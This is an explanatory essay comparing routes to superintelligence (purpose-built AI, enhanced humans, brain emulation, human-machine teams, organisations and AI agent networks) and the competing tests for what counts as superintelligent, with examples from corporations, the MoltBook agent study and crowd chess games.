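# Whether superintelligence must be a purpose-built AI or could arise from enhanced humans, institutions, human-machine teams or networks

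## The question and the candidate systems

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. Most people who use the word picture a purpose-built AI, an artificial system that a developer designs and trains as a single product to be highly intelligent. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that superintelligence could also come from genetically enhanced people, brains copied into software, people working very closely with computers, large organisations, or networks of AI programs that nobody designed as one mind. These writers disagree partly about what biology and engineering can achieve and partly because they started from different definitions, which matter more than is obvious at first.

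### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Much of the later discussion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human engineer. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this repeated improvement, with each round faster than the last, an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

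The first turn of the loop is hard to fault. If people built a machine that was a better designer than any person, it should be able to design something better than itself. The later turns need a premise that Good left unstated, that each gain in design skill leads to a further gain in the machine soon enough to keep the process going. This could fail if, for example, a machine were twice as good at design as its predecessor but the next improvement were four times as hard.

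Suppose the level of intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that dI/dt = kI. Growth is then exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. If the rate is proportional to I² instead, so that dI/dt = kI², each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, and I reaches infinity at a finite time, 1/(kI₀), where I₀ is the starting level. Only the second case fits the phrase "each round faster than the last". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, discusses this second kind of growth, called hyperbolic growth, as something that could happen once AI speeds up AI research. It also notes that in real, finite systems, frictions normally bend such a curve into an S shape long before it nears infinity. Automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows where its curve will bend.

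Good's definition of ultraintelligence covers only machines, so a company or a family of geniuses could not qualify, however capable it was. He did remark in passing that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. He also expected people and computers in very close partnership to perform the best intellectual feats, but only until an ultraintelligent machine arrived.

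The argument also depends partly on the restriction to machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no derivation for this figure. It is a guess, but a plausible one, because a builder can add parts to a machine or buy a second one and wire the two together, while parents cannot double a child's brain by spending twice as much.

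In 2014, an online group read *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the comments on *SRG 4*, one of the group's weekly posts, a reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's passage and asked whether the argument still worked. The logic mostly holds. One reply objected that even somebody three standard deviations above John von Neumann, a mathematician often used as the benchmark for brilliance, would lack the time and memory to be expert in every field at once. Another pointed out that a wasp could far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence. The second objection also applies to Good's machine. The first is a bigger problem for people, since a machine can have more memory or more copies. Improving people also involves a delay that improving machines doesn't, because whoever designs a better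 person has to wait for a child to grow up.

### Vinge's other roads

Two American computing pioneers described one alternative, the human-machine team, before Good's essay came out. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers could be coupled so tightly that together they would think in ways no human had before. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but allowed that the interim might last 10 years or 500. Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a trained person and their tools, language and working methods as one system that engineers could try to improve.

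It was a mathematician and science-fiction writer who turned this into a rival route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, named four means by which technology might get there, and expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
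- interfaces between person and computer so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, and contrasted it with AI. A section of *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) already had the phrase as its title. In 2008, according to Gizmodo's summary, Vinge used it narrowly, for human-to-computer interfaces, and listed biomedical improvement separately. In the wider sense, which is more useful for comparing routes, intelligence amplification means raising what humans can do mentally, by biology, tools or direct links to computers, instead of building a separate mind.

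Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on them ought to be easier than first finding out what people really are and then constructing machines that are all of that. He mentioned two biological precedents. One, openly speculative, is that early life may have started as an adjunct to growing crystals. The other is that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He also thought amplification was already under way, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

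The claim about AI has not held up well. It assumes that engineers must understand the mind before they can reproduce its abilities. Almost thirty years earlier, Good had suggested that designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because an artificial neural network with well-chosen settings, learning by positive and negative reinforcement, would largely learn to handle meaning without one. Modern developers work in roughly this way, training very large networks that acquire abilities no one programmed.

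The claim about people is better. Humans do have a head start, but that doesn't show how far enhancement can take them, and Vinge himself later sounded less hopeful about it. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still listed intelligence amplification as a path, but remarked that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He also noted that in networks of people and computers, the human side is limited to a few billion members however good the connections are, while the machine side has much more room to grow. The same notes include a path that was missing in 1993, "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through almost everything people make, and which also would not have to be designed as one mind.

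### Bostrom's definition and five paths

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies the definition and the list that most later writers start from. A superintelligence, in the wording that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes from the book, is any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every domain of interest. The machine has gone from the definition, and so has the waking up. With Good's wording, superintelligence has to be artificial because the definition makes it so. With Bostrom's, somebody has to go and look at what the other systems can do. (He also distinguishes three forms, by speed, by number of minds and by quality of thought, which bear on how to test for it.)

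Bostrom's five paths are artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and simulating it in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sets out his verdicts on the five paths in a single chart. He thinks AI and emulation can both reach full superintelligence, while biological enhancement alone may produce a weak form. He considers brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence because, as *SRG 4* explains, implants carry health risks, eyes and ears are hard to improve on as channels for information, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Networks and organisations matter mainly because they help people make progress on AI and emulation, although he allows that a large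 connected system might become superintelligent.

This ranking reflects a view about substrate, the physical stuff a mind runs on, such as neurons, computer chips or people exchanging messages. Good had guessed that computers would come to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, though he thought they would also need to match its parallel working. Bostrom made a stronger, more general claim in The Conversation in 2014, that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much anyone enhances it. He may well be right, but enhanced humans could still be superintelligent if the cortex's limit, though lower, is above the threshold for superintelligence.

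In the same article, Bostrom argued that enhancing people would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. On that view, biological enhancement is more a step toward AI than an alternative to it. He still found the biological path attractive because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

Both he and Vinge argued that having several paths open makes it more likely that one will reach the end. How much more likely depends on whether the paths can fail separately. Suppose there are five and each has a 20 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, it stays near 20 per cent. A commenter under *SRG 4* complained that there aren't really many paths and that they are not independent.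 Vinge's paper gives some support to the complaint, since he wrote that three of his four means depend in large part on better computer hardware.

### The candidates, and who needs to choose between them

Recent work by AI developers has again narrowed the set of candidate systems. Genewein and colleagues consider four pathways to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, new AI paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. All four begin from artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at human level. They also describe superintelligence as more capable than large human organisations, so a company or a state, one of Bostrom's possible routes to superintelligence, is now a standard that a superintelligence must exceed.

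Taking the older lists and the newer one together, purpose-built AI has five competitors. From the most human to the least, they are:

1. **Organisations**, meaning corporations, states and markets made up of ordinary people. These already exist and already do things that no individual can, so the doubt is about how wide their superiority is.
2. **Biologically enhanced humans**, chiefly through genetic selection or editing, where the doubt is about how far the gains go.
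3. **People joined to machines.** This includes brain implants and also the human-machine team, one or more people working with AI systems on a shared task and judged by their joint output. In the *SRG 4* discussion one reader held that people with better and better AI have no upper limit, and another answered that most of the superintelligence would then be coming from the AI.
4. **Emulated brains**, which start as a particular human mind but run on chips, and which somebody would have to set out to build.
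5. **Networks of AI agents.** A common name for the general version is patchwork AGI: general intelligence that appears in a network of AI agents none of which has it alone. Developers design the parts on purpose, and possibly nobody designs the whole.

Forecasters need to know which of these candidates are serious because each calls for different evidence. For AI, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly gains in computing power per dollar (about 1.5 times), hardware spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). That estimate is useful for tracking AI but not for assessing embryo selection or the design of institutions. The question matters to developers because a laboratory that justifies building superintelligence on the ground that it will come anyway, by one route or another, is relying on the other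 routes being real. It matters to lawmakers because the definition they choose affects what a statute covers. A statute that used Good's definition would cover a single machine but might miss a network of modest agents run by a hundred different firms, while one that used Bostrom's could, read literally, apply to a sufficiently capable corporation.

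## Deciding what would count as superintelligence

People who agree about nearly everything a large corporation can do still disagree about whether it is already superintelligent, because they use different tests. Four tests are in common use, and they differ so much that a system can pass one and fall short of another by a factor of a thousand.

### Better than any one person

The oldest and least demanding test compares the candidate with a single human. Good's definition and Bostrom's first one both used this test. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with social skills and wisdom counting as well as creativity in science. It did not specify what the intellect had to be made of, so a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue could all qualify.

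He nevertheless ruled out companies and the scientific community, for two reasons. They are not intellects, he wrote, and in many fields they do much worse than a human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The first reason only shifts the dispute to what counts as an intellect. The second is more useful, although a company could get round the conversation example by letting one employee speak for it. The company would then converse only as well as that employee, so it would not be much better at conversation than other people.

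The result also depends on which human sets the standard. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework defines its levels, from emerging to superhuman, by percentiles of human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that somebody still has to specify how percentiles translate into levels. The words "practically every field" matter just as much, because if one domain were enough, a pocket calculator would qualify for its arithmetic. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes the chess computer Deep Blue as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, a category that Bostrom also allows.

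### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects. In the definition given in EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry, the group as a whole far outdoes every thinking system that exists today, and does so in many broad fields.
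- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives need tasks that can be divided, and their members must spend time communicating. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually develop the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

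One difficulty with the scheme is that its forms have different baselines. A speed superintelligence has to outperform one typical human mind, while a collective superintelligence has to outperform the best existing collectives. Bostrom ties the second threshold to the early twenty-first century, and grants that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. A very fast but ordinary mind therefore qualifies while an aircraft manufacturer does not, even if the manufacturer can do far more. This makes sense if "superintelligence" is meant to pick out things that would be new to the world, but the term then doesn't mark a single level of ability.

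AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, applies the three forms to corporations and concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They are strong collective intelligences, but no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute. The site adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody has tested this, so it is weak support for treating quality as a separate form. Bostrom's comparison with other animals is stronger support, since no troop of chimpanzees, however large, will prove a theorem.

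### No mistake that a human could predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed a test based on errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. The agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you can't know that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because the agent could also use any reasoning that led you to that conclusion. Instrumental efficiency means that no human can reliably find a better plan for reaching the agent's goals than the one it follows.

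Both kinds of efficiency already exist in limited forms. Hardly anyone can reliably predict 10 per cent monthly moves in the share prices of large companies, so those prices are roughly efficient in the epistemic sense. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if one of the program's moves looks strange, the player should take that as a sign of having missed something. The full test is efficiency relative to all of humanity in all domains, and Arbital calls an agent that passes it "almost surely" superintelligent.

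The "almost" is needed because an agent that merely tied with the best human strategy everywhere would be efficient without far exceeding anyone. A system that beat every human institution by a wide margin would still fail the test if it had one bad habit that people could spot and correct for. The test measures whether people can find weaknesses in a system, which is related to how capable the system is but not equivalent to it.

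Companies fail this test. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as the company corrects a mistake that many investors had recognized for years, such as keeping a particular chief executive.

One reply on the same page objects that hardly any argument about superintelligence depends on efficiency, because neither the safety problem nor the economic value of a system changes in kind once it becomes smarter in every way. The answer to this reply concedes that efficiency often assumes more than the conclusion needs, but defends it as a compact way to tell superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. Both points seem right. Efficiency would be enough for many of the conclusions people draw about superintelligence, though few of them need it.

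### Better than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues compare a candidate superintelligence with an organisation because a single AI system may run as millions of instances at once, and they wanted to avoid deciding whether that is an individual or a collective. To qualify, the candidate must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on one problem with the technology and learning of 2010. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less, and do both on virtually every kind of task. With 10,000 experts, the low end of that range, the group puts in 100,000 expert-years, and the superintelligence has to do better within one calendar year.

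Limiting the human group to technology available by a set date keeps the standard for superintelligence from changing. People become more capable as their tools improve, and a group allowed to use any technology might win every contest by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

The group is also an ideal one. Genewein and colleagues mean the best that people recruited from the entire human population could achieve, through either the best individual or a team of the best size. Such a group never does worse than its best member, whereas real committees can. It is hard to estimate how much better it would do than real groups. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another reader thought it more important that earlier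 scientists had made the easy discoveries. If organisation is the problem, a perfectly coordinated field would far outperform any real one and the bar for superintelligence is very high. The bar is lower than it sounds if the easy discoveries have gone, because the ideal group would then get stuck in much the same places as real fields.

Nobody can run this contest literally, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) contains a version that people could run. An AI agent competes with panels of human experts on many families of tasks. Among other conditions, the agent must lead in every family by a statistically significant margin, for example two standard errors. Such a margin would show that the lead was real, but the lead could still be small because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. In a family of 10,000 tasks, an average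 lead of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation would be enough.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They don't adopt it, partly because it sets the bar even higher. If people can use AI to amplify their own abilities, they might still improve on what a system does alone even when it is far into the superintelligent range. The definition could also mislead people into thinking that humans would have no role once a system met it. Even if humans could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

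### A score that ignores the substrate

To give their definitions some formal grounding, Genewein and colleagues borrow a measure from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula puts that phrase into mathematics:

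Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins money when it is right.
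- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

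The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Deep Blue would score very low because it can play chess but can do nothing in the infinitely many other environments.

The measure applies to any substrate because π only connects a history to a next action. The formula doesn't refer to neurons or chips, and Legg and Hutter note that the agent could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". A company that receives messages and sends replies would also fit. Anyone who accepts this measure therefore has to accept that superintelligence doesn't have to be artificial by definition, though it doesn't follow that every substrate can reach a high score.

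The formula also leaves out speed and computing resources. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. An emulated scientist running at 100 times normal speed follows the same rule π as the original person and gets the same score, so on this measure Bostrom's speed superintelligence is no more intelligent than that person.

More seriously, K is not computable, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test. The ranking also depends on the reference computer, though Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple ones to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unfavourable choice makes the theoretically perfect agent score close to the minimum, while a suitable choice lets any computable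 rule score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that performance in environments of 100 bits or less determines almost all of the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor (the preference for simple hypotheses) to justify the weights. The formula makes the point about substrate clearly, but it is unsuitable for ranking a company against a machine.

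### What "requires AI" and "built as such" can mean

The claim that superintelligence requires AI has three readings, and each calls for different evidence.

The claim that superintelligence must be AI, if meant **in principle**, says that no system without AI could pass the chosen test, given any amount of time and effort. One physically possible counterexample would refute it. Genewein and colleagues make the claim true by definition, because they define superintelligence as artificial. Anyone who applies their test to other candidates therefore has to drop the word "artificial" and keep the contest.

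If the claim is about what is possible **in practice**, it means that no route without AI will lead to superintelligence through methods that people could realistically develop and would be willing to use. The relevant evidence concerns the limits and drawbacks of those methods, such as how far genetic selection can raise intelligence.

Read as a claim about the **first arrival**, it means only that the first superintelligence will be an AI or contain one. This could be true even if enhanced humans would have become superintelligent a century later, and it depends on how fast the routes are advancing relative to each other. A person can consistently reject the claim in principle but accept it for the first arrival. Bostrom comes close to this position, since his definition doesn't mention machines and he expects smarter people to bring machine superintelligence sooner.

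"Built as such" has degrees as well:

1. **Designed whole.** One developer makes a purpose-built AI.
2. **Assembled from AI parts.** Developers build the agents, and the superintelligence is the network they form, whether or not anyone planned it.
3. **AI parts with people.** Humans do some of the thinking, as in a human-machine team or a company that runs partly on AI.
4. **No AI at all.** The system consists of enhanced people, or of ordinary people organised well.

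An emulated brain is hard to place on this scale, because engineers would build it deliberately as one product but copy the mind rather than design it.

It helps to state both the reading and the degree. If a network of AI agents run by many firms were the first system to pass, the prediction that the first superintelligence would require AI would be true, but the prediction that it would be purpose-built would be false.

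### Scoring three systems

Possible candidates for superintelligence include a company with 50,000 ordinary employees, an emulation of an able scientist that runs 100 times faster than a brain, and MoltBook, a real social media platform where more than two million AI agents post and comment without assigned roles or a shared task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook in *Superminds Test*, the first large test of whether such a population becomes collectively intelligent by itself.

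| Test | Large company | Emulated scientist, 100 times faster | MoltBook network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better than the best individual in practically every field | No. Far ahead on work that divides, about level with its best employee elsewhere | No. Far ahead on speed, but no better on problems beyond the scientist's talent | No. Worse on hard questions than a single leading AI model |
| Bostrom's three forms | None, though closest to collective | Speed only | None |
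| Efficient relative to humanity | No. Outsiders often see its mistakes | No. It keeps the scientist's biases | No. Agents that simply answered each other would do better |
| Outperforms tens of thousands of experts, about 10 times faster | No. It is roughly the size of the group to beat | No, except perhaps on problems that one mind must think through in sequence | No |

The company's mixed result in the first row follows Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion.

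The emulation's result in the last row is mostly a matter of arithmetic. It does 100 years of thinking in a calendar year, against the group's 100,000 expert-years, so it falls short by a factor of 1,000. The shortfall matters only where work can be divided. On a problem that a single mind has to follow step by step, each expert has at most ten consecutive years, and the emulation does ten years of thinking in about five weeks. It would win on such a problem if the emulated scientist was as good as the best of the experts. A thousand copies could supply the missing labour, but they would be a collective whose members all had the same training and blind spots.

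The evidence for the network's failure is firmer than the evidence in the other two columns, because researchers tested the network. Li and colleagues count a group as collectively intelligent if it outperforms its best member. They write this as g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ, where fᵢ is what agent i achieves alone and g is what the group achieves under interaction pattern I. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted tasks with known answers. Some tasks required hard reasoning, others required agents to combine scattered information, and the easiest were tasks like counting in turn.

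The network did badly at every level. Most posts received no reply, and threads rarely went beyond one reply. Agents that did engage could often combine the information correctly, so the main problem was that so few took part. This is strong evidence against expecting intelligence to emerge from large numbers of agents alone. It is much weaker evidence about networks whose designers make the agents cooperate, or about agents more capable than those on the platform in April 2026. A group of very weak agents could also satisfy the formula by outperforming its best member, without coming close to passing any of the four tests.

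### Low tests and high conclusions

The most common error in this debate is to call a system superintelligent because it passes a low test, then draw a conclusion that holds only for systems that pass a high one. For example, someone might argue that a company is superintelligent because it can design an airliner, which nobody can do alone, and then conclude that companies could overcome all human opposition because a superintelligence could. This argument first uses "superintelligent" to mean "better than one person at some things" and then to mean "better than everyone at nearly everything". The same error underlies the reassuring argument that society would cope with machine superintelligence because companies are superintelligences and society copes with them. Arbital objects to both uses of the analogy between companies and superintelligence.

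Experts can make this mistake as well. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence in his book. His speed and collective forms of superintelligence also have unequal baselines, which shows how easily the standard can shift.

The opposite error is to insist on a demanding test and treat anything that fails it as harmless. A system with one predictable weakness is not efficient, but it could still be dangerous if nobody finds the weakness in time.

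We can avoid both by starting from the conclusion and asking what ability it depends on. Comparison with one person is the right test for whether a system could replace the best engineer. Efficiency is a closer test for whether people could catch and correct the system's errors. Testing whether a system could outdo the rest of the world's science requires comparison with tens of thousands of experts.

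That contest is also the best way to compare routes to superintelligence, because every candidate faces the same opponent, whether it is one mind or many. The standard is severe, and systems that fall well short of it could still change the world. The fast emulation fails it but is still a speed superintelligence, so arguments about what it could do should rest on its speed.

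## Testing corporations, states and markets

Institutions have existed for millennia, so we can observe what they do instead of forecasting it. Some writers hold that they are already superintelligent. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they all "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own".

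Weyl's observation is true of corporations, states and markets, but it is also true of a pub quiz team, since four friends can usually answer more questions together than any one of them could alone. Establishing that institutions are superintelligent in Bostrom's sense requires evidence that they are far better than people at nearly everything.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different comparison in a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future* (2022) excerpts at length. He wrote that machines without any insight already surround us and that "we just call them corporations". He criticizes what corporations pursue and says little about how well they think. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that corporations and the AIs people fear both push hard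 toward one goal while ignoring most of what humans value. But he denied that this makes the fears absurd, arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and nobody concludes that such plants will never exist. The similarity between corporations and AIs doesn't help Weyl's case either, because something can pursue a goal single-mindedly and still be bad at reaching it.

Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist at Berkeley, argued in the LessWrong forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* that many organisations are already more intelligent than humans and actively work to become more so. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, had defined superhuman intelligence to him as the ability to match or beat people at just about every skill. Benthall proposed instead to judge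 an organisation only on skills that matter to its goals, so an oil company's inability to compose music wouldn't count against it.

Benthall's rule about goals is too generous, because Deep Blue had every skill its goal required and would also pass. His point about hiring is stronger. An organisation that needs a flute player can hire one, which makes it general in a way that a chess computer isn't, but it will play the flute only as well as the person it hires. The more of an organisation's ability comes from computers, the less it is an alternative to AI, so a fair test would assess people using ordinary tools.

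Bostrom's old objection that companies are not intellects looks weaker than it did. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations are group agents, meaning collectives that people can usefully describe as having their own beliefs and goals. He pointed out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if the company and its leader were the same agent. But a company can be an agent without being especially intelligent. Kuipers also thought that corporations lack imagination, the ability to picture something that doesn't exist yet, and that individuals are far ahead of them in innovative design.

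### What people gain by working together

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists ways in which a group can outperform its members. The simplest is parallel work, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Specialisation lets a hospital treat far more kinds of illness than any one doctor could, but it doesn't make the hospital's best surgeon any better.

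Groups also catch mistakes. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved reasoning and word problems much more often than individuals did. Two of the problems went unsolved, but even on those, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and members usually spotted errors in each other's suggestions rather than their own.

Averaging people's guesses works because random errors cancel. If guesses at a weight have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n guesses has an error of σ/√n, so 100 people cut the error to a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, the error of the average never falls below √0.2 × σ, or about 45 per cent of one person's error. People in the same institution often share errors because institutions tend to hire people with similar training and then give them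 the same briefing.

Markets combine knowledge through prices. When a graphite mine closes, the price of graphite rises, and pencil makers use less of it without needing to know that the mine exists. This lets many strangers coordinate with little communication. But markets respond to what people will pay for, and they can't solve a research problem directly. Someone can offer a prize or a contract for a solution, but a firm or a person still has to find it.

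Early experiments suggested limits to the benefits of working in groups. In a 1938 experiment, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 experiment, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

### Why adding people stops helping

Designing an airliner suits a company because engineers can divide the work. Once they have agreed how much load a wing must carry and where it joins the body, the wing team can work for months without consulting the engine team, and tests will reveal many of the mistakes. In Go, a stone in one corner can change the value of stones across the whole board, so someone has to consider the whole position, and a team can't simply assign each member a corner. Arbital observes that major strategic decisions are more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest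 employee".

Adding people also speeds up a job only to a limit, because some steps must follow one another. If those steps make up a fraction s of the job, n people can do it at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one person. With s at one-tenth, a company of 50,000 is less than ten times as fast as a single employee.

A large state could still do well in the contest that Genewein and colleagues propose, where the opponent is an ideal group of experts with ten years to work. If the state employed a million experts for one year, they would put in ten times as many expert-years as a group of 10,000 would in ten years. The state might win if the problem divided perfectly. But if the group spent two of its ten years on a chain of reasoning in which each step depended on the last, no number of people could finish within a year, though a machine that thought faster could.

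Talking takes time as well. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for a team of ten and about 1.25 billion for a company of 50,000. Companies reduce the number of links by having most people talk only to a manager and a few colleagues, but news must then pass through several people to reach the top.

Communication between people also carries little information. A commenter on Benthall's post estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits per second, compared with 10 million for the optic nerve. The figures are rough, but the gap is so large that their accuracy hardly matters. The same commenter noted that armies and emergency services cut their delays to seconds, with the trade-off that their members are more limited in what they can do.

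Some tasks can't be divided, but a group can still have everyone try and keep the best attempt. This helps much less than one might expect. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and each person independently contributes one idea. The middle column below gives the expected quality of the best idea, in standard deviations above the average. The last column assumes that the people choosing judge imperfectly, with ratings that have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality.

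| Number of ideas | Best idea | Idea chosen by imperfect judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Going from 100 people to 100,000 adds less than two standard deviations to the expected quality of the best idea. Imperfect judges with an idea from every person on Earth would do only about as well as perfect judges with 1,000 ideas. Real groups would probably do worse, because their members' ideas overlap. But if a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, as may be true in science, large groups can achieve more than the bell curve predicts.

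The last column matters most for superintelligence, because an organisation of humans can only adopt ideas that some human recognises as good. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the strongest of the game. If a member of a human committee had suggested it, the others would very likely have voted it down.

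### World champions against the crowd

Chess has come close to a direct test, since organisers have several times let thousands of people vote on moves against one of the world's best players.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Anand, 2024 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | More than 50,000 | About 70,000 | More than 143,000 |
| Format | Standard chess, one move a day | Online vote | Freestyle chess, 24 hours for each vote |
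| Length | 62 moves in four months | 29 days | 32 moves in 46 days |
| Known help for the crowd | Four young analysts, a grandmaster commentator, a forum, chess programs | None reported | Five coaches, a forum |
| Result | Kasparov won | Anand won | Draw |

After Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet majority vote in 1996, the organisers of the 1999 game recruited four young players to recommend moves to the crowd. One of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a growing tree of variations that included the suggestions and refutations people posted on the forum, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including move 18, when the other three analysts all wanted something else and her choice won by 43 per cent to 35.

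So the crowd played well largely because one person combined its work. Chess programs also helped it check variations, but those that people could run at home in 1999 were far weaker than today's. Kasparov himself sometimes consulted two other players, and he later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Viswanathan Anand's win fits the pattern but is harder to interpret. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* reports that he checkmated his 70,000 opponents, but gives no rules about coaches or chess programs, so it is unclear how much help the crowd had.

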